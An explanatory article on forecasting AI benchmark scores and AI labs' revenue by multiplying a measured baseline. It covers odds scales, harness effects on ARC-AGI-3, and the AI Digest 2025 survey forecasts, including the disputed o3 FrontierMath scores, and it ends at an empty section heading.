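# Forecasting AI benchmark performance from a measured baseline and an expected multiple

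## How a measured baseline and an expected multiple make a forecast

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule. Anyone with access to a model can run the test and report a score. On GPQA Diamond, a model answers 198 hard science questions, each with four options, and its score is the percentage it gets right. On SWE-bench Verified, it tries to fix 500 faults taken from real software projects, and automatic tests check which fixes work. Some benchmark scores are lengths of time or speeds instead of percentages, and some organisations combine many tests into a single index.

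Developers release new models every few months and testers run them on the same benchmarks, which produces a series of results that a forecaster can try to extend. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes extending a trend as the most widely used statistical forecasting technique. In its best example, a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the strongest chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. Chess ratings are well defined and public, but most early AI forecasts were about something much vaguer, such as "machine intelligence". Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this may be why most of them did badly.

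Extending a trend takes only two numbers. The baseline, B, is the measured value from which the forecast starts, with its date and the conditions under which testers obtained it. The expected multiple, M, is the factor by which the forecaster expects that value to grow before the target date. The forecast is their product:

F = B × M

The multiple can be a plain judgement ("sales will triple"). It can also come from a doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is D days, and t days separate the baseline from the target date, then

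M = 2^(t/D)

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that on 6 March 2027 a testing group reports a time horizon of 60 minutes for the best coding agent. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. A forecaster wants the value for 31 December 2027, which is 300 days away, and past results suggest a doubling time of 150 days. That gives two doublings, so the expected multiple is M = 2^(300/150) = 4, and the forecast is 60 × 4 = 240 minutes, or four hours.

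If the baseline is 20% too high, the forecast is 20% too high, whether the target date is next month or three years away. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the length of the forecast, because the doubling time is in the exponent. With a doubling time of 120 days instead of 150, the multiple rises from 4 to about 5.7 over 300 days, and from 16 to 32 over 600 days. Checking the baseline is therefore worthwhile for short forecasts, but nearly all the risk in long ones comes from the growth rate. Starting from a baseline of 60 minutes when the right figure is 50 puts the forecast about 40 days ahead at the expected rate.

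### Why the method can survive a misread question

Forecasting questions often include the latest value. Suppose the forecaster above mistakenly believes that the 60 minutes refer to tasks the agent completes 80% of the time. She still expects horizons to quadruple, so she multiplies 60 by 4 and answers 240. Her answer is still a forecast of the 50% horizon, which the group will use to settle the question, because the 60 minutes she started from was a 50% horizon.

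Looking back on her forecasts for 2025, Ajeya Cotra concluded that she had misread a revenue question, but that her answer was still comparable because she had multiplied a supplied baseline. She would not have been so lucky working from memory. If she had recalled an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and multiplied it by 4, her answer of 48 minutes would have been too low by a factor of five before anyone had measured any progress.

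The protection works only if the printed baseline and the resolution (the value finally accepted as the answer) use the same definition, and the multiple, M, suits both the question's definition and the one the forecaster had in mind. If 80% horizons grow more slowly than 50% horizons, mistaking one for the other still skews the forecast, because the forecaster chooses M for the wrong definition.

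### Splitting the error

Suppose the testing group reports exactly 240 minutes on 31 December 2027, matching the forecast. By then, the group has found a fault in its March scoring, and the correct March value was 50 minutes. It has also given its agents better software, and the December agent reaches only 160 minutes with the old software.

Three definitions turn this into arithmetic. The true baseline is what a correct measurement would have given on the baseline date, here 50. The true multiple is the like-for-like result at the target date divided by the true baseline, here 160/50 = 3.2. The conditions factor is the reported result divided by the like-for-like result, here 240/160 = 1.5. Multiplied together, the three give back the reported result, since the 50 and the 160 cancel. Dividing by F = B × M then gives

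actual / forecast = (true baseline / baseline used) × (true multiple / expected multiple) × conditions factor

In the example, that is 50/60 × 3.2/4 × 1.5 = 1. The baseline was too high and progress fell a fifth short of the expected multiple (the real doubling time was about 179 days), but a change of software offset both errors. A forecaster who took the accurate forecast as evidence for a 150-day doubling time would carry the mistake into the next forecast.

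This calculation is often impossible because the conditions factor requires running the same system under both the old and the new conditions. Without that run, the December result in the example shows only that the score rose to 4.8 times the true baseline, which any mixture of better agents and better software could explain. Similarly, if nobody rechecks the baseline, its error gets counted as part of the multiple.

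Even running a system under both sets of conditions gives a factor for that system only, and other systems may gain more or less. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) addresses the general case with a linking function, a fitted line that converts scores on an old version of a test into scores on a new one. On a logarithmic scale, a slope of 1 means that the same factor applies to every system. For two versions of the time-horizon test run by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, Costa estimated a slope of 1.206, so the conversion factor changed with the score.

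### Scales that allow multiplication

This method assumes a quantity that can sensibly double. Time, money and speed qualify because they have no upper limit and a value of zero means there is none of the quantity. A percentage cannot exceed 100, and forecasts made by multiplying quickly reach that limit.

Take a score of 55%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, measured about that for the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond. What would it mean for the model to become "twice as good"? Doubling the score gives 110%, which is impossible. Halving the failure rate takes it from 45% to 22.5% and gives a score of 77.5%. The third option is to double the odds, the success rate divided by the failure rate. The odds are 55/45, or 1.22, and twice that is 2.44, which corresponds to a score of about 71%. The same three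 treatments from other starting points look like this:

| Starting score | Score doubled | Failure rate halved | Odds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 52.5% | 9.5% |
| 55% | 110% (impossible) | 77.5% | 71.0% |
| 90% | 180% (impossible) | 95% | 94.7% |

Doubling the odds nearly doubles a score near 0% and nearly halves the failure rate when the score is near 100%. Doubling the score itself makes sense only at the low end, and halving the failures makes sense only at the high end. Halving the failures would raise a score of 5% to 52.5% and a score of 90% to 95%, and few people would call those steps the same size.

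There is a more principled argument for odds in Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The slope and difficulty vary by benchmark, and the capability by model. Rearranging the equation shows that the logarithm of the odds equals slope × (capability − difficulty). A fixed gain in capability therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, wherever the model starts on the curve. That factor depends on the slope, so an odds multiple that worked on one benchmark may be wrong for another.

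The curve also needs the right floor and ceiling. Ho and colleagues note that random guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question, and that errors in the questions can hold the best attainable score below 100%. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so its floor is 25%. With that floor, a 55% score corresponds to odds of 30/45, and doubling them gives about 68%, three points less than the simple calculation gives.

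Some indices behave like a logarithm, and for these the forecaster should add an expected gain to the baseline instead of multiplying it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models on one scale using the method of Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and describes both these numbers and the zero point they imply as arbitrary. Percentage gains are therefore meaningless on this scale. Ten per cent above GPT-5 is a gain of 15 points, but it would be 5 points if Epoch had chosen numbers 100 lower. Differences in points are still meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a 15-point gain corresponded to a time horizon about eight times as long.

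Ho and colleagues give the same relation as a formula on their own scale, time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58). They found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year. That gain multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, which is a doubling roughly every four months. Cotra forecast the top ECI score for the end of 2026 by adding expected growth to the existing score. The top score was 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year, and she predicted 169. Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results come in, which can change a model's score even if nobody has retested it, so the baseline needs the date of the edition as well as the number.

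The method for splitting the error must match the scale. For percentages, the three factors apply to the odds, while on an index they become three differences that add up to the total error.

### The conditions behind a score

People quote benchmark scores as if they were properties of a model, like its price. Costa writes a score as the product of a whole measuring arrangement:

Y(m, b, v, p, r, j, t) = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

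In Costa's equation, Y is the reported score, θ is the model's ability, which nobody observes directly, and ε is random error. The function h converts ability into a score and is specific to the benchmark and its version. Costa does not fit the equation to data. He calls it an accounting identity that shows the assumptions behind a trend line.

- m is the model.
- b is the benchmark, and v is its version, including which tasks the testers in fact ran.
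- p is the protocol: the prompt, the tools, and the scaffold (or harness), the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and submits its answers.
- r is the budget for running the model, such as tokens, attempts or computing resources.
- j is the judge, meaning the person, program or second model that marks the answers, with its scoring rule.
- t is the date of the observation.

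A comparable forecast holds b, v, p, r and j fixed and lets only the model and the date change.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* collects measurements of how much a score depends on the way a benchmark is run. Different prompts and sampling settings moved one open model between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, a difference within the range of chance for 198 questions. Scaffolds matter far more. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The version of the benchmark can also differ. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems because of trouble with its infrastructure. A model that solved 70% of those 477 problems and would have failed the other 23 would score 66.8% on all 500.

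Some conditions are easy to overlook. Anthropic's engineering blog describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding test, under six settings for computing resources, because a strict memory limit can stop a program that would otherwise have finished the task. Another such condition is the service through which a tester reaches the model. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on one agent benchmark between its own interface and the standard one. Costa's notation has no separate letter for this service, so it has to be included in the protocol.

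Disagreements of this kind affect the baseline directly. Anthropic had reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Epoch AI measured at 55% (±3 points, averaged over 16 runs). Epoch attributed the gap to differences in evaluation settings but could not say which, since testers often don't report the prompt and sampling settings they used. A forecaster who expected the odds to double would have predicted about 79% from Anthropic's figure and 71% from Epoch's. Costa proposes that forecasters state the version, scaffold, tools, judge and budget along with the number, which seems a minimal requirement and adds only a sentence.

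### One model, one day, two scores

The largest documented effect of a harness on a leading model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. Players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score measures how efficiently the AI completes levels, not the share of games it wins. Under the rule in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each completed level is the human action count divided by the AI's action count, squared. If a typical person needs 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it earns 1% for that level.

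*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on 3 September 2026, reports two headline scores for OpenAI's new model. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models and lets the model decide which notes to carry forward. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

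The two headline runs also differed in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. The first used the maximum and the second the "high" setting, so both p and r changed. Runs at equal effort isolate the harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 1.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 1.7 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 1.8 |
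| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 2.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 5.6 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 2.7 |

So the conditions factor for this model ranges from 1.6 to 5.6, depending on a setting that many reports leave out. It also doesn't carry over from one model to another. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had found that retaining reasoning and compressing conversations tripled the score of its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). A forecaster who applied that factor of three to Astra's 62.7% would get 188%.

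After the launch, journalists spread a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness and admitted that TNW's own coverage had repeated the mismatch. On the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, a ratio of about 8 rather than nearly 13.

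The Standard harness suits comparisons between companies, and the Provider Adapter shows what a customer might get from the model with its maker's features switched on. ARC Prize now reports both with labels. But if someone had asked in spring 2026 for "the best ARC-AGI-3 score by September" without naming a harness, two answers 37 points apart would have been defensible.

Even after a harness is chosen, the multiple depends on the baseline. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the best score at the benchmark's release as 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are about 125 and 200 times that, mostly because the baseline was so close to zero. The earlier launch post from ARC Prize (2026) put frontier AI at 0.26%, which makes the same 62.7% a 241-fold rise. Between the two reports, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the foundation changed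 the scoring rule to compare AI with the median human player on each level instead of the second-best. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives a reasonable explanation, that ARC Prize wanted to reduce the influence of lucky runs. But the rule squares the ratio of human actions to AI actions, so if the median player needs 1.4 times as many actions as the second-best player, the change roughly doubles an AI's score on that level.

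Under the scoring rule's weights, a score of 0.50% takes very little performance. The test used for outside models has 55 games, and the first level of a five-level game counts for one fifteenth of that game's score. An AI that finished the first level of about four games at human efficiency, and nothing else, would score 0.50%. The designers deliberately made those first levels easy and accept that random play sometimes completes them. Ho and colleagues met a similar problem with new benchmarks: when nearly every model is on the flat bottom of the S-curve, the data give little information about where the steep part begins, and their method tends to overestimate the test's difficulty. A forecaster with such a low baseline does better to predict the score directly, with a wide range, than to multiply the baseline.

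## The forecast of AI companies' revenue for the end of 2025

A forecast of revenue, rather than of a benchmark score, makes the clearest first case because the forecaster later explained how she thought she had made it. In January 2026, the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she thought she had reached her December 2024 answer by multiplying a baseline the organisers had supplied. The case is also simpler than most because measuring revenue involves no scaffold or token budget, so nearly all of the error must come from the baseline or the multiple.

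### The survey and its question

AI Digest, a project of the organisation Sage, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It recruited people through Twitter, its mailing list and its contacts, and had 421 respondents after filtering the data, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). The respondents forecast five benchmark scores, OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models, public concern about AI, and revenue. Every question was optional, and 317 people answered the one on revenue.

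Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task, and more cheaply, by 2030, so as a group they were not sceptical of AI progress. Epoch AI, in an analysis written with AI Digest, describes them as fairly junior: 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less.

AI Digest asked for the "sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues" by 31 December 2025. (xAI is Elon Musk's AI company.) Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. To help respondents, AI Digest supplied recent figures under a heading about the end of 2024:

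- OpenAI had reached $3.6 billion in August 2024.
- Anthropic expected to reach $1 billion by the end of the year.
- xAI had reached $0.1 billion in November.

These add up to $4.7 billion, the baseline. The median forecast was $16 billion. Cotra, who answered on 13 December 2024, said about $17 billion. The resolution was $30.4 billion, nearly double either forecast. (Cotra gives the baseline as about $4.5 billion and the result as $30.5 billion, which makes little difference.)

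Other people who saw the question also tended to forecast too low. Seven forecasters on a public prediction site gave a median of $15.7 billion (Metaculus, *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported*, 2024). Nine members of a Harvard student group gave a median of $18.2 billion when Metaculus (2025) ran the question for them. Both groups were tiny, but the result was above the upper quartile of each group's forecasts. In the main survey, 111 people gave a usable range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 57.7% of those ranges contained it, the lowest rate among the seven questions for which Epoch AI checked this.

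### A misreading that may not have mattered

Cotra first blamed her error on having thought the question was about total revenue for 2025. When revenue is growing fast, that total is much smaller than the annualized figure at the end of the year, because it includes the weaker early months. If combined revenue had grown at a constant rate from an annualized $6.4 billion at the start of the year to $30.4 billion at the end, the year's total would have been about $15.4 billion, half the final annualized figure.

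The actual total was close to her $17 billion. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* put OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 at more than $13 billion, and Anthropic later reported $4.59 billion for the year, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Together, these come to at least $17.6 billion before adding xAI. It looks as if she accurately forecast the companies' revenue for the year, but the question asked for a different figure.

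Cotra rejected this explanation. She concluded that she "must have" multiplied the baseline supplied with the question, which was annualized. That would make her answer annualized too, and its match with total revenue a coincidence. The same multiple applies, at least roughly, to both yearly totals and annualized figures, because both grow by the same factor when revenue grows at a constant rate.

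But "must have" is a deduction made a year later, and the question's background notes allow another explanation. They also contained OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for all of 2025. Someone who misread the question could have started from that number, added a few billion for growth at the other two companies, and also ended up near $17 billion. That answer would have been a full-year forecast, which isn't comparable with the resolution. Cotra's version is plausible, since $17 billion is 3.6 times the printed baseline and she had heard elsewhere that AI revenue was growing three- or fourfold a year, but nobody can check it now.

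Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made the same argument about every respondent who multiplied the printed figures. Epoch AI also reviewed the 33 written explanations of respondents' revenue forecasts. Nine explicitly referred to annualized revenue, two were clearly about the full year, and the other 22 were too vague to classify, such as "extrapolate previous trends". Epoch takes this as weak evidence that most people read the question correctly. It is weak because the 11 clear cases are only about 3% of those who answered, and people who explain their forecasts may also read more carefully.

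### A baseline four months out of date

The printed baseline of $4.7 billion was too low because its $3.6 billion figure for OpenAI dated from August, and the company grew quickly over the next four months. Epoch AI puts annualized revenue at the end of 2024 at about $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic, for a total of $6.4 billion. Cotra got the same total from a friend who had looked into it. This total leaves out xAI's negligible $0.1 billion, and its figure for Anthropic is slightly lower than the one AI Digest printed, so the whole increase over the printed baseline comes from OpenAI.

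A careful respondent could have closed most of that gap using AI Digest's notes, which also gave OpenAI's annualized revenue for December 2023 as $1.6 billion. It grew to $3.6 billion by August 2024, a factor of 2.25 in eight months, or 1.5 every four months. Extending that growth to December gives $3.6 billion × 1.5 = $5.4 billion, almost exactly the figure that Epoch later used. Adding the printed figures for Anthropic and xAI brings the baseline to $6.5 billion.

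### How much of the shortfall came from the baseline

With a year-end figure in hand, the shortfall in Cotra's forecast splits into two factors. The result was 30.4/17 = 1.79 times her forecast. The true baseline was 6.4/4.7 = 1.36 times the one she used. Her expected multiple was 17/4.7 = 3.62, while revenue in fact grew by 30.4/6.4 = 4.75, which is 1.31 times as much. The two parts multiply back to the total:

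1.79 = 1.36 (baseline) × 1.31 (multiple)

Slightly more than half of Cotra's error, measured on a logarithmic scale, therefore came from the baseline, which someone else had given her. With the right baseline and the same multiple, she would have forecast about $23 billion. She similarly judged that, if the $6.4 billion was right, she had been "only somewhat too bearish".

The same calculation for the survey median gives a shortfall of 1.90 and a slightly larger error in the multiple. The last row of the table shows Epoch AI's test of what respondents would have forecast from the correct baseline.

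| Forecast | Amount | Expected multiple | Total shortfall | Due to baseline | Due to multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | $17B | 3.62 | 1.79 | 1.36 | 1.31 |
| Survey median | $16B | 3.40 | 1.90 | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| Epoch AI's test | $19.2B | 3.00 | 1.58 | none | 1.58 |

Epoch AI chose a multiple of 3, the top of the range of two to three times a year that many of the written explanations mentioned. With the correct baseline, that gives $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion, so Epoch rightly concluded that the stale baseline was not "the full story". Even the median's own multiple of 3.4 gives only about $21.8 billion. Epoch also thought the miss had more to do with how wildly revenue grew than with the baseline, but the median forecast gives that view little support. Its two errors were nearly the same size, with the baseline too low by a factor of 1.36 and the multiple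 by a factor of 1.40. Epoch's test makes the growth error look bigger because it uses a lower multiple than the median forecast implies.

The split assumes that people treated $4.7 billion as a year-end figure. Suppose a respondent instead noticed the August date, expected revenue to grow 2.5-fold a year, and allowed for 16 months of growth. Her multiple would be 2.5^(16/12), or 3.4, and her forecast would be $16 billion, the same as the median. Giving her the December baseline of $6.4 billion would not improve her forecast, because she would then allow for only 12 months of growth, and 6.4 × 2.5 is also 16. All of her error would come from the growth rate. Cotra clearly did treat the baseline as a year-end figure, since she compares it directly with the $6.4 billion. The evidence doesn't show whether the median respondent did the same, though AI Digest's heading would have encouraged that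 reading.

Extending each company's trend separately gives a total surprisingly close to the actual revenue. In the printed figures, OpenAI's revenue grew by a factor of about 3.4 a year, which takes $5.4 billion to $18.2 billion. Anthropic's grew from $0.1 billion in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, a factor of 6.3 a year, and another year at that rate gives $6.3 billion. The two add up to $24.5 billion, against a median forecast of $16 billion. A single multiple for the combined total probably won't account for the rise in the overall growth rate as the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. However, a trend based on two press reports is unreliable, and it is easy to find a calculation that works once the answer is known.

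Part of the remaining error may also come from how revenue was defined. The companies choose how to compute the figures they publicise. xAI also bought the social network X while the question was open, so AI Digest planned to estimate how much of xAI's revenue came from AI. The baseline and the result are both too imprecise to reveal a small change of definition, and the split above assumes there was none.

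### The forecast of $110 billion for the end of 2026

In the same January 2026 post, Cotra forecast the three companies' combined annualized revenue for December 2026. Her median was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She started from the 2025 resolution of $30.5 billion and described the forecast as "a ~5x increase", in line with her best guess for growth during 2025.

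The $110 billion forecast doesn't match a fivefold increase from $30.5 billion, which would give $152.5 billion. It is 3.6 times the baseline. Her guess for 2025 does fit the corrected baseline, since 30.5/6.4 is about 4.8. The multiple behind her forecast a year earlier, which had turned out too low, was also 3.6, whether by coincidence or habit.

The Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post still had both numbers on 30 June 2026, with no correction. Ajeya Cotra has returned to her 2026 forecasts at least twice. In a follow-up early in the year, she revised her time-horizon forecast but not her revenue forecast. In August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she scored ten predictions about AI capabilities and again did not mention the revenue figure. The number to score is $110 billion, because she gave it as her median, with a range around it. However, she may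 have meant a number nearly 40% higher, which matters if the forecast is used to judge her view of growth.

The question is still open, and the latest figures date from early December 2026. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before. It cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who largely blamed the weak reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), published by Fortune on 4 December, repeats the claim without adding a separate source for the number.

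On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources for a much higher figure, annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion at OpenAI. But OpenAI told investors that month that it was at about $50 billion, according to iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Quarterly revenue supports the lower figure. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, cites a person familiar with the matter for revenue of $10 billion from July to September, up nearly 50% on the previous quarter. That is an annual rate of $40 billion at the middle of the quarter, and six more weeks of growth at the same pace brings it to about $49 billion by the end of September. A forecaster who used $70 billion as the baseline would have started 40% too high.

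Anthropic's figures are more reliable because the company had to file them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Mint reports revenue of roughly $17 billion for the third quarter, or $68 billion annualized. That is the rate around the middle of August, though, and the rate in December could be quite different.

Adding OpenAI's $50 billion brings the total to about $118 billion, which is above Cotra's median even without xAI. The total combines a November figure with a summer one, and the two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes all sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. OpenAI's annualized figure also combines active subscriptions with a projection from recent usage, so it is not strictly one month's revenue times 12.

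The final total depends mostly on Anthropic. Its quarterly revenue grew about 145% in the second quarter, from $4.73 billion to about $11.6 billion, and about 47% in the third. *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned that growth could decline further. If Anthropic kept growing 47% a quarter until mid-December, its annualized revenue would reach about $113 billion. With OpenAI at $50 billion, the total would be $163 billion, or 5.4 times the 2025 baseline. If Anthropic stopped growing in August, the total would stay at $118 billion, or 3.9 times the baseline. Cotra's stated median is slightly below this range, and the fivefold increase she described is within it.

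## The survey forecasts of five benchmark scores for the end of 2025

The AI Digest survey that produced the $16 billion revenue forecast also asked for the best score any AI system would reach on five benchmarks by 31 December 2025. Between 345 and 380 people answered each question. The tests ask an AI system to do the following:

- RE-Bench: improve the starting code for seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as fine-tuning the language model GPT-2.
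- SWE-bench Verified: fix real software faults, all from Python projects.
- Cybench: find and exploit security holes in 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- OSWorld: carry out 369 ordinary computer tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts.
- FrontierMath: solve several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Median forecast | Resolution | Expected multiple | Actual multiple | Result / forecast, in odds |
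|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.03 (plain ratio) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.79 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.77 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 20 | 20 | 1.03 |

The last column compares odds, except for RE-Bench, whose scores are not percentages.

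Epoch AI judged the respondents basically right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, fairly close on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, and wrong only on Cybench. Their 80% ranges also held up reasonably well. Between 70% and 87% of them contained the result, depending on the benchmark, and Cybench had the lowest share. But several of the baselines and results in the table are less reliable than they look, which affects the FrontierMath forecast most.

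### What AI Digest accepted as a score

AI Digest let systems use any tools and any scaffold, as long as the computing power cost no more than a person's wages for the same task and the system had no unfair advantage over the people who had taken the test.

Because of the second condition, the limit on attempts varied by benchmark. People working on RE-Bench can see their scores as they go, so AI Digest let an AI system make many attempts and keep the best, according to Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7*. (Manifold is a prediction market that copied the survey's questions and rules.) Teams in hacking competitions can usually submit several answers, so the limit on Cybench was ten, according to Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* On the other three benchmarks, only one attempt counted.

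Lifland says in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he decided which published results met these conditions, and that he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason.

### Two baselines that moved during the survey

On 20 December 2024, three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI had not yet released o3 but claimed it scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, where the record had been 55%, and about 25% on FrontierMath, where the record had been 2%. Several weeks after the survey opened, AI Digest updated the reference numbers printed with its questions. By Lifland's count, 138 people on the leaderboard made their predictions before the o3 announcement and 275 after it.

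A forecast of 40% on FrontierMath meant a 20-fold rise in a year for someone who started from 2%, but only a 1.7-fold rise for someone who started from the 24% that AI Digest printed after the announcement. Both forecasters would receive the same mark for accuracy, even though they had very different views of how fast AI would improve.

The published median of 40% looks accurate because it pools a group of forecasts made before o3, whose median was far too low, with a larger group made after it, whose median was too high. Epoch AI reports that the earlier median was "around 30%" below the result and the later one about 10% above it. These must be percentage points, because *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) says that o3's 24% had already beaten the earlier median. That puts the earlier median at about 11% and the later one at about 51%. The earlier group expected scores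 to grow about fivefold from 2%, but they grew 20-fold. The later group expected slightly more than a doubling from 24%.

Cotra answered the survey a week before the announcement, and her results were similar to the earlier group's. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

The late update also affected the SWE-bench answers. Epoch AI found that some people with low forecasts had reasoned from 55%, the score of Amazon's coding agent. It thought they probably did so because of the update's timing. Their forecasts should have pulled the median down, but the median was 88%, which was still too high.

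Both new baselines had problems under AI Digest's rules. Binksmith and colleagues did not accept the 71.7% on SWE-bench because, they said, it was the best of five attempts. A programmer fixing a real fault doesn't have the hidden tests needed to pick the best of five fixes. The best acceptable score at the end of December was 62%. On FrontierMath, o3 might have cost more to run than the rules allowed, so AI Digest estimated the costs of o3 and of human mathematicians and interpolated between them. The resulting 24% was an estimate, which AI Digest called its "best guess".

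### OpenAI's 25% and Epoch AI's 10%

OpenAI claimed that o3 scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On 18 April 2025, after OpenAI had released o3, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%. Expressed as odds, OpenAI's figure is about three times Epoch's.

At least three conditions differed between the two tests. The first was the computing budget. At the December launch, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, attributed the score of over 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computing power on each problem. OpenAI's published December results also included a lower score that matched what Epoch later found, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. The second was the model. OpenAI had tested a prerelease version,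 while the public one was "tuned for chat/product use", as Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent independent test says try 10* (2025) reports. The third was the set of problems, which had changed since December, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

Separating these effects would have required running the December system on Epoch's setup. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI wrote on the forum LessWrong that Epoch didn't know what OpenAI's higher scores meant. He suggested they came from some combination of extreme computing budgets, tools, scaffolding and majority voting, in which a model answers many times and submits its most common answer. He was "pretty sure" that the public had no way to get such performance from the model. OpenAI also announced two scores for the smaller o3-mini, one of at most 10% and another of at least 25%, and Epoch measured 11%.

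OpenAI's figure was harder to trust because OpenAI owned most of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and can see their questions and solutions except for those in a holdout set, which Epoch was still preparing. Epoch's lower score is poor evidence of whether OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, because OpenAI could see most of the ones Epoch used. Comparing scores on the holdout set with scores on the rest would be a better test.

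Traders in the Manifold market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* argued at length about whose score should settle the forecast. One said that an earlier market had already paid out for a score above 30% because OpenAI had announced 32% for o3-mini, and he agreed with that decision because the rules allowed any scaffold. Another replied that a score is useful only for comparison with other scores obtained in the same way. AI Digest eventually used Epoch's evaluations for the 40.7%, although its 24% baseline came from OpenAI's claim.

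The change of source makes it hard to judge the people who answered after o3. If the median respondent in that group started from 24% and expected the odds to rise 3.3-fold, their forecast would be 51%. Epoch's April score for o3 was 10%, but the highest score in its later data was 18.7%. A 3.3-fold rise in the odds gives 27% from a baseline of 10% and 43% from a baseline of 18.7%. So the group was either far too pessimistic or almost exactly right about growth, depending on which of Epoch's measurements of o3 is the better baseline.

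### The errors in FrontierMath

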